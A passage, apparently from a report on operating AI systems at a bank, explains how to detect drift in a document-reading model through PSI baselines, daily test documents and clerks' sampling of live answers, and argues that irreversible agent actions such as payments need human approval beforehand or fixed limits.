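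The choice of baseline matters for prompts as well. Suppose questions about crypto-assets grow from 5% of requests to 17% over a year, one percentage point a month. The PSI between consecutive months is at most 0.002, too low to draw attention. Compared with the start of the year, it reaches 0.16, which is enough to trigger an investigation.

Sorting prompts into groups treats everything in a group as equivalent, a drawback the *Framework* acknowledges. Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. If an employer's payroll software switches from writing 2,500.00 to writing 2.500,00, the payslip's embedding hardly changes, but the model might now read the income as 2.5. The bank also has to keep the embedding model fixed, or an update to it will look like a change in what people ask.

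The bank therefore needs two further checks. Running a few of the old test documents through the model every day will catch a change of version almost at once. To catch changes in the documents, clerks have to check a random sample of live answers.

The clerks' check is slow to detect a change. The bank receives about 77 applications per working day. Suppose clerks check 20 of them. If the error rate jumps from 4.3% to 10%, they will have found about 20 errors after ten working days, instead of the expected nine. That is enough to be fairly sure something has changed. By then the model has misread about 77 documents, 44 more than usual, and the bank may have approved many of the loans.

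A two-week delay is tolerable for misread payslips, because the bank can correct the files later, but not for a failure that does its harm the first time it happens. If an agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account, the monitoring system will record the payment only after the money has gone. For actions like that, the bank needs either a person to approve each one beforehand or a fixed limit on what the agent can do.
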